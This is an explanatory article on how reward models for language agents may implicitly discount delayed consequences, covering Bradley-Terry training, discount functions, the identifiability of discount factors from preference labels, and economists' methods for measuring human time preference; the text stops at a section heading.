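# Implicit discounting and time preference in reward models for language agents

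## Reward models, discounting and the question of delayed consequences

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit the network to records of which response a human or AI judge preferred, and use its scores to train the language model. The judge usually decides right after reading the response, but some of the response's effects arrive weeks or years later. If the scores give those later effects less weight than immediate effects of the same size, the reward model discounts the future, much as a person does when they choose a small payment today over a larger one next month. The discounting is implicit because no engineer chose a rate for it.

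Suppose a student with an assignment due at midnight asks an assistant for help. One response gives the finished answer, and another explains the method and leaves the last step to the student. The finished answer saves time that evening and probably secures the mark. Learning the method takes an hour that night and helps, if at all, in an examination three months later. A judge comparing the two responses sees the request but not how the student does in the examination. If judges tend to pick the finished answer, a reward model fitted to their choices will score such answers higher, and an assistant trained on those scores will give them more often.

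Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this narrow focus on in-the-moment preferences "alignment myopia" in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Their review of education research reports that tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning, and that generative AI can also support learning when teachers or designers structure its use with care. Without that structure, students may learn less and overestimate their competence. This evidence concerns people who use finished assistants and includes no measurements of a reward model's scores. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that training on short-term preferences is not the only cause of the harms they describe.

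*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining the mechanism. Labels from a single session are plentiful and easy to collect, whereas evidence of regret or progress towards a goal is rare and arrives late, so training relies on the single-session labels. The paper also distinguishes three roles an assistant might play: a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks along with the user, and a coach who challenges them. These roles complicate the assignment case. A student who already knows the method and needs sleep may reasonably want the concierge, and a judge who picks the finished answer for that student has not neglected the future. A preference for quick help is therefore weak evidence of discounting unless we know what the judge believed about the later benefit.

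### From preference labels to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard three-step pipeline in detail. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example exchanges so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect preference labels and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model, called the policy, responds to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third.

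A reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. What ties that number to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p above zero and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

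P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The function σ converts any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 means an even split among judges, a gap of 1 means about 73% choose A, and a gap of 3 means about 95% do. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. So if 73 judges in 100 choose the finished assignment over the lesson, the loss is lowest when the finished assignment scores about 1 higher.

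The label doesn't record why the judge chose. Some of the 73 may have thought about the examination and decided that tonight mattered more, while others may never have thought about it. Both cases produce the same split, and so the same gap.

The final step can magnify that gap. The policy is trained to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is a fixed weight times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy maximises this objective exactly, the odds between two responses equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap / penalty weight). With a weight of 0.2, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 150. Real training runs stop well short of the exact maximum, but a moderate majority among judges could still turn into near-uniform behaviour in an assistant, so even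 a slight tilt against later benefits would be worth finding.

Other training weakens such a tilt before it reaches users. Lambert describes preference training as now one of three main groups of methods, alongside the initial fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

### Discount functions

Economists describe the weight of a later outcome with a discount function D(t), which gives the present value of an outcome at delay t as a fraction of its value if received immediately. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews the three forms of this function that matter most for reward models.

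Exponential discounting multiplies value by a constant discount factor γ for each unit of delay, so D(t) = γ^t. It is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning and in economics, where Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937. Under hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, which usually fits people's choices better. Present bias multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate by an extra factor β < 1, so D(t) = βδ^t for t > 0, while D(0) = 1.

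With hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.013 per day, $100 due in 30 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 30), or about $72 today. At k = 0.005, it is worth about $87. The higher rate is roughly the average among the 60 adults in the control group of *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999). The heroin users in that experiment discounted about twice as fast, which would reduce the value of the same $100 to about $56.

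A single figure of this kind does not determine the shape of the discount curve. All three functions below value $100 in 30 days at $72 today, but they give very different values for $100 in a year.

| Discount function | $100 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.989 per day | $99 | $72 | $2 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day | $99 | $72 | $17 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.72, δ = 1 | $72 | $72 | $72 |

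The shape of the discount function also determines whether preferences stay consistent as time passes. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Exponential discounting rules out this reversal because the choice depends on how 100 compares with 110γ at either date. Present bias with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 produces it. Tomorrow's $110 is worth only $88 now, less than $100 in hand, but when both sums are a month away, both are multiplied by 0.8 and the larger is preferred.

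The reversal can lead an agent that acts in many steps to start a plan and then abandon it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) that can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home at 0, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and the agent goes home without using the membership. Exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such a reversal. The assignment has a similar structure, with the effort tonight and the benefit later, and a language agent whose choices followed a hyperbolic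 curve might likewise begin a long task and drop it at the stage that requires effort.

### Impatience and uncertainty

People have many reasons to care less about a later outcome, and the delay itself is only one of them. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for the effect of the delay itself and "time discounting" for the combined effect of all the reasons. The corresponding terms for reward models are "pure time preference" and "apparent discounting".

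Of the other reasons, uncertainty is the hardest to separate from impatience. A perfectly patient person who thinks there is a 1% chance each day that a promised payment will fall through would value $100 in 30 days at 100 × 0.99^30, or about $74. This is nearly the figure for an impatient person at k = 0.013. A constant daily risk produces an exactly exponential curve. If the person does not know the daily risk, and their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average discount factor is 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic form. Neither curve is therefore enough to show that a person is impatient.

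Experiments partly support this. Frederick and colleagues report one by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, who offered people a choice between 100 florins immediately and 110 in a month. When both payments were certain, 82% chose the smaller sum, but only 39% did when each payment had a 50% chance of being made. Halving both probabilities should not affect a pure dislike of waiting, so much of the apparent impatience seems to have been a preference for the one payment that felt completely safe.

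Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a more general version of the problem in *Why wait? Optimal rules for intertemporal decisions across life history, economics and machine learning*. They write the value of waiting as a reward that grows with time multiplied by a discount function that shrinks, and show that a decision to wait depends only on the difference between the two rates. Someone who sees only the decision therefore cannot tell slower reward growth from steeper discounting. A judge who expects the student to forget the method within a month will give the same labels as a judge who does not care about next month. The remedies would differ, because better information about learning might change the first judge's choice but would not change the second's.

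### Four places where later outcomes can lose weight

The labeller's judgement comes first in the pipeline. The labeller may be impatient on the student's behalf, doubtful about the benefit, or unable to see it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes this last point about feedback in general, arguing that a one-shot judgement at the time of the interaction can mislead when the consequences come later.

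A reward model's scores may not reflect its labellers' time preferences. The model learns whatever features of the text predict the labels, and some of those features have little to do with consequences. If patient labellers saw long-term advice mostly in vague, rambling responses, the model could learn to score long-term advice lower even when it is well written. The opposite error is just as possible, and surveying the labellers would not reveal either one.

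The training algorithm has its own discount factor, γ, which engineers set by hand. It discounts rewards by the number of steps (tokens or actions) until they arrive, not by how much time passes for the user. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1% of its weight, even if every label came from a patient judge. Preference training usually uses γ = 1, which removes the algorithm's discounting but doesn't correct any short-sightedness in the reward model's scores.

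The remaining evidence comes from the trained policy's own choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and various other sums after 1 to 60 months, and a hyperbolic curve closely fit GPT-4o's answers. This pattern may come from a reward model, but it may equally come from GPT-4o's pretraining text, much of which was written by people who discount the same way.

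Evidence about one of these places does not settle what happens at another. A policy may not be short-sighted even if the labellers were, because later training may correct or outweigh their influence. And if a policy gives a patient answer about money, we can infer little from it about how its reward model would score the two responses to the student.

### Why the rate has to come from the scores

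In classical reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ is an explicit number in the objective. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace that framework to control problems with clearly defined goals, and contrast it with reward models that compress the varied preferences of many people into one function. An ordinary reward model maps a text to a number and has no discount parameter such as γ, k or β. Researchers cannot simply recover γ from the labels either, because different combinations of values and discount rates can produce the same choices.

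Discounting therefore has to be inferred from how the scores change when only the timing of an outcome changes. Dividing the score of a delayed outcome by the score of an immediate one does not measure the discount, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes the ratio but leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged. For example, scores of 2 for "now" and 1 for "later" would give a discount of 50%, while the equivalent scores of 12 and 11 would give about 8%.

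Finding two options with equal scores avoids the difficulty, because adding a constant to both scores leaves them equal. If a reward model gave the same score to advice to take $100 now and advice to take $139 in 30 days, and if value is proportional to the sum, then the discount factor D(30) would be 100/139, or about 0.72. This would measure apparent discounting, but it would not show whether the cause was the delay itself, a learned association between delay and risk, or the wording of the advice.

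## What preference labels can and cannot reveal about a discount rate

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it. Whether preference labels make the discount factor γ identifiable depends on what the judges had in mind when they chose. Under the assumption behind most reward-model training, the labels would not reveal how much weight the judges gave to later outcomes, even if the judges compared every possible pair of responses any number of times.

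### One step and two steps

The partial-return model divides behaviour into steps and gives each step a reward. It assumes that a judge compares two stretches of behaviour, or segments, by adding up the rewards in each. With discounting, a segment's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The probability of choosing segment A over segment B is σ(total of A − total of B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with totals in place of scores.

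Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, work out what happens when each segment has only one step. The total is then γ⁰r₀, which equals r₀ whatever γ is, so

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r₀(A) − r₀(B)).

When a judge compares single steps, the discount factor does not affect the labels. A judge with γ = 0.99 and an otherwise identical judge with γ = 0 give the same labels, so collecting more of them cannot reveal γ. Language-model training is the main case, because it usually treats a whole response as one step. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow are examples.

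In an invented scoring of the student's assignment, the finished answer is worth 4 tonight and nothing later, while the lesson is worth 1 tonight and 5 in the examination. If the comparison covers only tonight, the finished answer leads by 3 and about 95% of judges choose it, however much they care about the examination.

With two steps, γ reappears:

gap = [r₀(A) − r₀(B)] + γ[r₁(A) − r₁(B)].

The contribution of a second-step difference doesn't determine γ by itself, since a factor of 0.9 on a difference of 2 contributes 1.8, and so does a factor of 0.6 on a difference of 3. But if two events worth 2 and 1 can happen in either order, putting the better one first gives 2 + γ and putting it second gives 1 + 2γ, so the gap is 1 − γ. Another comparison, where only the first event differs, gives a gap of 1, which fixes the scale, so the two comparisons together determine γ.

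Even then, the discount rate can have little effect on the labels. At γ = 0.9, about 52.5% of judges would want the better event first, and at γ = 0.99 about 50.25% would. Distinguishing the two by two standard errors takes roughly 2,000 labels on that one pair. The method also requires an event to have the same reward whenever it occurs. But a reward model that reads text can learn one value for "relief tomorrow" and another for "relief next year", which makes the discount part of the rewards.

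Labels can also fail to reveal how long a task should take. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the totals of two undiscounted segments of equal length by the same amount, so the labels don't change, but the best behaviour may change completely. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent in a maze with a reward of −1 per step should reach the goal quickly, but if the reward is +1 per step, it should avoid the goal for as long as it can. If an agent's tasks vary in length, learning the wrong constant would look like a strange attitude to time that no judge held. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) dealt with the problem by adding 50 segment pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset, and found that the alternative model described next did about as well without them.

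### Judges who look past the end of a response

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge by partial return. They imagine two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

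Their alternative is the regret model, in which judges consider how far each step fell short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the value of situation s if the agent acts optimally from there, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of the step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and judges tend to prefer the segment with less regret. Because Q* equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows, γ affects the choice even when the segment has only one step.

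In the assignment, the finished answer has Q* = 4 and the lesson has Q* = 1 + 5γ. A judge with γ = 0.9 values the lesson at 5.5, so the finished answer has a regret of 1.5, and about 82% of such judges choose the lesson. Judges with γ = 0.45 value the lesson at 3.25, and about 32% of them choose it.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable even when γ is unknown. They call a model identifiable if unlimited labels lead to a reward function and discount factor with the same best policies as the judge's own, so the recovered γ may still be wrong. The 82% split fits γ = 0.9 with an examination worth 5, γ = 0.5 with an examination worth 9, and γ = 0 if the lesson is worth 1.5 more than the finished answer on the night, all equally well. So one-step labels from these judges depend on γ, but γ can't be inferred from them.

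The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a study in which Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare short segments of a delivery game played on a grid. The game gave +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and a small penalty for each stretch of road. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and it led to better policies. This is evidence about how people label a game that has no discounting and whose rules they have learned. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true where labellers lack expertise. Someone comparing two replies to a student does not know how each would affect the student over the next three months.

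*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the judge only has to predict what would happen under the policy being judged, not under the best possible policy. It also notes that most existing work still assumes undiscounted partial return.

### Impatience and what the labeller can see

A labeller who considers future outcomes may still notice only part of them. In another example with invented numbers, a labeller weights the examination by 0.9 but notices only half of the lesson's benefit. The examination then contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25 to their judgement, the same as if they had noticed the full benefit and weighted it by 0.45. The labeller chooses the lesson about 32% of the time.

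A labeller who sees the whole benefit but really does weight it by 0.45 gives identical labels, and so does one who has no impatience but thinks there is a 45% chance that the student will remember the method. The labels depend only on the product of these factors, so they cannot be used to separate them. That requires changing one factor while the others stay fixed. Hindsight feedback is one way to do this. If the first two labellers both learned how the examination went, the first one's weight would rise to 0.9 and the second one's would stay at 0.45.

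Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate present bias. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study choices in which utility t periods ahead is weighted by βδ^t. They prove that for any β and δ, some set of utilities fits the observed choices perfectly. Extra assumptions about the utilities can narrow the candidates to a finite number of (β, δ) pairs. But in simulations of a simple three-period model where both factors were formally identifiable, the data gave a precise estimate of the product βδ and poor estimates of β and δ separately.

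### Scores that already contain a forecast

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if judges choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by partial return, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed. For judges with γ = 0.9, the lesson would score 0 and the finished answer −1.5. These scores already include the value of the examination, discounted by the judges' own γ.

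An exact advantage function gives the best action in every situation a score of 0. If an agent keeps choosing the best action, its future value is therefore 0 under any discount factor γ, so the γ that engineers choose for policy training doesn't matter.

Developers commonly train a chat assistant as if each turn were a separate task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns. (The γ between tokens within a response is a separate setting, usually 1.) If the scores are ordinary rewards, this training ignores everything after the current reply. If they are advantages, they already include the later effects that the judges foresaw. The computation is the same in both cases, so a γ of 0 in the training code is only weak evidence that an assistant neglects later turns. Stronger evidence has to come from the scores or from the assistant's behaviour.

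The argument is exact only when the learned advantage is exact. Real scores contain errors, and their overall level is arbitrary because labels fix only the differences between them. An undiscounted agent maximizes its total score by repeating a loop of actions forever if some loop has a positive total, and by stopping if every loop has a negative total. Across 1,080 training runs in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted whether using the scores as rewards helped or hurt. An agent scored at every step could therefore delay finishing, or rush to finish, for reasons unrelated to anyone's time preference.

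An advantage also depends on the environment in which the judges made their forecast. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking the logarithm of each choice's probability as its reward always explains a person's choices perfectly. That "reward" is an advantage, and it can predict the wrong behaviour once the consequences of actions change. If the school replaced the examination with coursework, the lesson's lead of 1.5 would be out of date, and the score would not show how much of that lead had come from the examination.

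### Correcting for impatience afterwards

Skalse and Abate's theorems suggest that a developer cannot, in general, correct for impatient labellers by inferring rewards with the labellers' own discount function and then training the policy with a more patient one. The theorems concern rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour, not from preference labels, but the same problem arises when labellers make a simple choice.

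Suppose someone can take x now or y one step later, and gives the later reward a weight of 0.5. Waiting is worse by 0.5 both when x = 1 and y = 1 (0.5 against 1) and when x = 3 and y = 5 (2.5 against 3), so both cases produce the same split, with 62% taking the immediate reward. With a weight of 0.9, waiting is still slightly worse in the first case (0.9 against 1) but much better in the second (4.5 against 3). The developer therefore cannot tell from the original choices whether correcting the weight to 0.9 should reverse the preference.

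Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is nearly universal, arising in any environment of bounded length where the agent's actions affect which situations it reaches. Whenever two discount functions put different relative weights on the next step, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second.

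Discounting that is not exponential raises another question, about which moment's preferences should count. In the gym example from the previous section, with its rewards of −1, −16 and 30, the hyperbolic agent values the plan at +1 at the start, but values the rest of it at −1 once it has bought the membership. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways for an agent to handle this:

| Agent | How it decides | What it does |
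|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the preferences it had at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Makes a new plan at each step, expecting to stick to it | Buys the membership, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would not exercise | Goes home without buying |

All three have the same rewards and the same discount function. The sophisticated agent behaves exactly like a person with no interest in exercise. The naïve agent's behavior reveals more about its discounting. An exponential discounter with these rewards buys a membership only if γ is above about 0.59 and, once it has bought one, exercises whenever γ is above about 0.53. So it never buys a membership and then abandons it, and an agent that does so without making a mistake isn't discounting exponentially.

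The same conflict could enter a reward model's training data. Judges with this hyperbolic curve will prefer the plan that includes exercise if they compare whole plans at the start. If the developer asks them about the second step when it arrives, they will prefer going home. A reward model for agents that learns from both kinds of label will be trained on contradictory targets, even if the judges are perfectly attentive.

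Such reversals are also useful evidence. Abbring and colleagues conclude that their standard method works poorly because it doesn't capture reversals well, and suggest looking at whether people will restrict their own future options. Someone who asks a friend to keep their phone until an assignment is done probably expects their preference to reverse, which we couldn't learn from a single choice between two replies.

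### Labellers with different discount factors

Reward models usually learn from many people, and a group can show a discounting pattern that none of its members has. In a second illustration, two equally large groups of labellers both discount exactly exponentially, one with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.99. The third row of this table shows the average of their values.

| Weight on an outcome after | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months |
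|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient group (0.9) | 0.900 | 0.282 | 0.002 |
| Patient group (0.99) | 0.990 | 0.886 | 0.547 |
| Average of the two | 0.945 | 0.584 | 0.274 |
| Exponential at 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.507 | 0.034 |

The average starts out like an exponential curve with a monthly factor of 0.945, then falls far more slowly. After five years it is eight times as high as that curve, because almost all of the remaining value comes from the patient group. The average also produces preference reversals. An extra 3% is not enough to justify waiting one month from today (1.03 × 0.945 is about 0.97), but it is enough to justify waiting from month 59 to month 60. A researcher who found this pattern in a reward model might wrongly report that the labellers discount hyperbolically.

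Averaging two groups' values only approximates the result of fitting a reward model to their pooled labels. The fitted model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, which implies nearly the same value gap as averaging their values only when the gaps are small. If one group's gap is −3 and the other's is +1, the average gap is −1, but the pooled labels imply a gap of about −0.45. The apparent discount can therefore depend on the size of the stakes as well as on the delay.

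*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that such a mixture can keep an agent from following the plan it values most. In its example, a person values play at 0.5 per day with γ = 0.5 and work at 0.3 per day with γ = 0.9, and adds the two discounted totals. Working every day is worth 3.00 and playing every day is worth 1.00. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, the most of the plans considered, so the person plays today. The calculation is the same each day, so the person ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00.

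Pitis then proves that the problem is general. If the component preferences can have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can combine them consistently while meeting some mild conditions. One of these is that the combination must be indifferent whenever every component is. A reward that also depends on history can combine them, for instance by no longer rewarding play once the person has had their day off. A reward model that reads the whole conversation has access to the history, so the theorem doesn't rule out a consistent mixture. But the model would have to learn the right dependence from the labels, and labels on isolated replies contain little information about it.

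### Whether there is a single γ to find

The calculations so far mostly assume that each judge has one discount factor. Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that rational preferences need not have a fixed one. The argument starts from seven axioms, including that preferences are consistent over time and that events in the very distant future stop mattering. These axioms imply a formula that looks like ordinary discounting, except that the factor can vary with the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is still discounted in the long run.

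A fixed γ can't represent some preferences that seem rational. For example, a walker on a cliff has three parallel paths and values following the low one forever at 100, the middle one at 0 and the high one at 50. The walker can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and also assigns values to several routes that include jumps. If a model with one state per path and γ = 0.9 has to match the walker's values for the low path and the routes with jumps, it values the high path at −30 and the middle one at −20, which reverses the walker's ranking of those two paths. Pitis proves that the same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

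A fixed γ can still describe the best behaviour. Pitis shows that for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct optimal policy and the correct values for that policy. The errors appear among the inferior options, which is a problem for reward modelling because many labels compare two imperfect responses. The result also means, again, that good behaviour is compatible with almost any discount factor. In practice, it is better to measure discounting separately for domains such as money, health and study before averaging the results into one rate, because a person or a reward model might be patient about one and impatient about another without being inconsistent.

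### What would identify a discount factor

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer people's preferences from the choices they make over time. Suppose a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, and we know the reward of one action in every situation and the odds of moving from any situation to any other. The other 20 rewards and the discount factor are unknown, but the choice frequencies supply only 20 independent numbers, too few to determine all 21 unknowns. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95.

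To estimate a discount factor, economists need a variable that changes a person's expected future without changing the present. For example, the expected resale price of a textbook affects what the book will eventually cost a student, but not how useful it is this term. If demand responds strongly to resale prices, students are looking ahead. Economists call the assumption that such a variable does not affect current utility an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord prove that this restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one. It does yield a single value in problems that consist of deciding when to stop, and using several such variables together can eliminate false candidates. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) adds that applied studies have also relied on further assumptions, such as a particular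 formula for the payoffs.

Rawat and Rust mention that observing experts with different planning horizons can also identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

All of these results depend on an assumption about noise. The usual model of dynamic choice has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry, and that form turns a 73% majority into a gap of 1. Abbring and Daljord note that if researchers assume almost nothing about the shape of the noise, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data. A discount rate estimated from preference labels therefore depends partly on the curve chosen to fit them.

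The economists' method suggests collecting labels for the same benefit at different delays. Suppose that adding an immediate saving of $50 to a response raises the log-odds of its being chosen by 0.8, and that adding the same saving a year from now raises them by 0.4. The weight at one year is then 0.5. Without the immediate version, the 0.4 could reflect a large benefit heavily discounted or a small one barely discounted. Indifference points, where the two options score the same, also avoid this problem of scale, but neither method separates impatience from doubt about whether the saving will arrive.

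Existing datasets may contain few comparisons that differ mainly in when a benefit arrives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preference labels identify differences in reward only across the comparisons that the data cover. If a training set has no comparisons of this kind, the labels provide almost no information about delay, and the reward model's response to it will come from pretraining and from whatever other text features happened to predict the judges' choices.

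## How economists measure time preference in people

Since the 1980s, economists have run experiments designed to isolate the timing of a benefit, which preference datasets may rarely do. The experimenter usually offers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, then changes one of the sums or the delay until the person's choice flips, which marks the indifference point. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) reports a literature search in which more than 60% of 222 publications used choices of this kind.

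All of this evidence is about people, although researchers have since put some of the same questions to language models. The human participants were not comparing an assistant's responses, so the results are relevant to reward models only as a guide to what labellers might do.

### Finding an indifference point

A multiple price list presents the choices in order. A person might choose between $10 today and $11 tomorrow, then $10 today and $12 tomorrow, then $10 today and $13 tomorrow. If they take the $10 twice and then choose to wait, their indifference point lies between $12 and $13. Assuming that value is proportional to money, D(1 day) is between 10/13 and 10/12, or 0.77 and 0.83. Price lists are quick, and the ordering makes inconsistent answers less common, but people may also infer from the listed sums what a normal answer looks like. In two studies that Cohen and colleagues review,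 people discounted less when they filled in a blank ("$10 today is as good as $__ tomorrow") than when they chose between given sums.

Kirby's Monetary Choice Questionnaire, the source of the k = 0.013 used earlier, has 27 fixed items. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, from beezdiscounting, gives this example: "Would you prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days?" A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 54 = 55/(1 + 117k), which makes k about 0.00016 per day, so anyone who takes the $54 has a higher k. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* quotes another item, which offers $25 now or $60 in 14 days. Someone indifferent between those has a k of 0.1. Someone who takes the $54 but waits for the $60 has a k between these two values, and the other 25 items narrow the range.

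The items come in small, medium and large delayed sums. The scorer finds the k that fits the most answers within each size, then takes the geometric mean of the three, as *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* describes. *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders* explains that the order of the items is unrelated to the amounts, the delays or the implied rates. Respondents therefore cannot follow a trend down the page as they can with a price list. The questionnaire's main limitation is that k is meaningful only if the hyperbolic curve is right, which the score does not test.

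Titration bases each question on the previous answer. In *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition*, participants chose between £1,000 after a delay and a smaller sum immediately. In one run the smaller sum started at £5 and rose until they took it, and in the other it started at £1,000 and fell until they refused it. Averaging the two runs limits the influence of the starting point. If someone's indifference point for a one-year delay were £700 in the rising run and £600 in the falling run, the average of £650 would give D(1 year) = 0.65. Repeating this at several delays shows the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. Madden, Petry and colleagues did this at seven delays, from one week to 25 years.

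Titration works less well with real money, because a participant who understands the procedure can act impatient early on to be offered larger delayed sums later. Most titration experiments therefore use hypothetical money. This may matter little, since Cohen and colleagues find no clear evidence that people discount real and hypothetical payments differently, though many of the comparisons are small.

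### When curved utility looks like impatience

The calculations so far assume that $200 is worth exactly twice as much to a person as $100. If the second $100 is worth less than the first, an experimenter who makes this assumption will overestimate the person's impatience. For example, someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $139 in 30 days earlier gave D(30) = 0.72. If the value of a sum is its square root, then D(30) is √100/√139, or about 0.85. Under this assumption, more than 40% of the apparent discount came from the lower value of each additional dollar.

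Steffen Andersen and co-authors therefore measured the curve separately, with a second price list of gambles. One item might offer $25 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. Anyone indifferent between the two has the square-root curve, since half of √100 equals √25. They estimated both curves jointly and found an average discount rate of about 10% a year in a sample of Danish adults. An earlier study of a similar Danish population had found a rate of 28% under the assumption that value is proportional to money.

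The correction depends on what else the person is spending. If they already spend $100 a day, an extra $100 moves them along a flatter part of the curve, and the same answer gives

D(30) = (√200 − √100) / (√239 − √100) ≈ 0.76.

With $1,000 of other spending, it gives 0.73, and the correction almost disappears. Researchers seldom know how much other spending to assume. The method also assumes that the same utility curve applies to a person's choices between gambles and their choices over time.

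Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, tested that second assumption by measuring both in the same students. Their method, the convex time budget, lets people split a payment between two dates instead of choosing one. Each of 97 students made 45 decisions, dividing 100 tokens between two dates each time. In one decision, a token was worth $0.16 if assigned to today and $0.20 if assigned to 35 days later. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount will put every token on whichever date is better, while someone with a curved utility function may prefer some money on each date.

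Suppose a student assigns 56 tokens to today and 44 to the later date, which pays about $9 on each date. Because the payments are equal, any difference in the value of an extra dollar between the two dates comes from the delay. The student could still trade $1 today for $1.25 later and chooses not to, so D(35) = 1/1.25 = 0.8, whatever the shape of the curve. Economists can infer that shape from how sharply the split changes when the token values change.

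The average estimated discount rate was between 25% and 35% a year, with no evidence of present bias. Almost 35% of the students behaved as if value were proportional to money. A student's curvature in the token task was unrelated to their answers about gambles, which suggests that joint estimation gets the wrong correction from the gambles.

### Cancelling utility out

The direct method of Arthur Attema and co-authors measures discounting without estimating utility. The experimenter fixes a regular payment, such as an extra $10 a week, and looks for the point that divides a period into two equally attractive parts. Suppose someone would be equally happy to receive the $10 in each of weeks 1 to 24 or in each of weeks 25 to 52. Each week's payment is the same, so its utility cancels from both sides of the comparison, and the first 24 weeks together carry as much weight as the last 28. If the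 discounting is exponential, the discount factor is about 0.994 per week, or 0.73 per year. The method needs no gambles, but it assumes that an extra $10 is equally useful every week and that a payment in one week does not change the value of a payment in another.

Varying the delay while keeping both sums fixed has a similar effect. If someone will wait at most 10 days to get $30 instead of $20 today, but will wait 15 days when the $20 is a month away, their discounting is not exponential, however they value the two sums. Keith Ericson and Jawwad Noor built a test on this principle. Cohen and colleagues note that it can reveal the shape of a discount function but not its level. José Luis Montiel Olea and Tomasz Strzalecki's related method also recovers the level, but it assumes the present-biased form βδ^t.

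### Distrust of the payer

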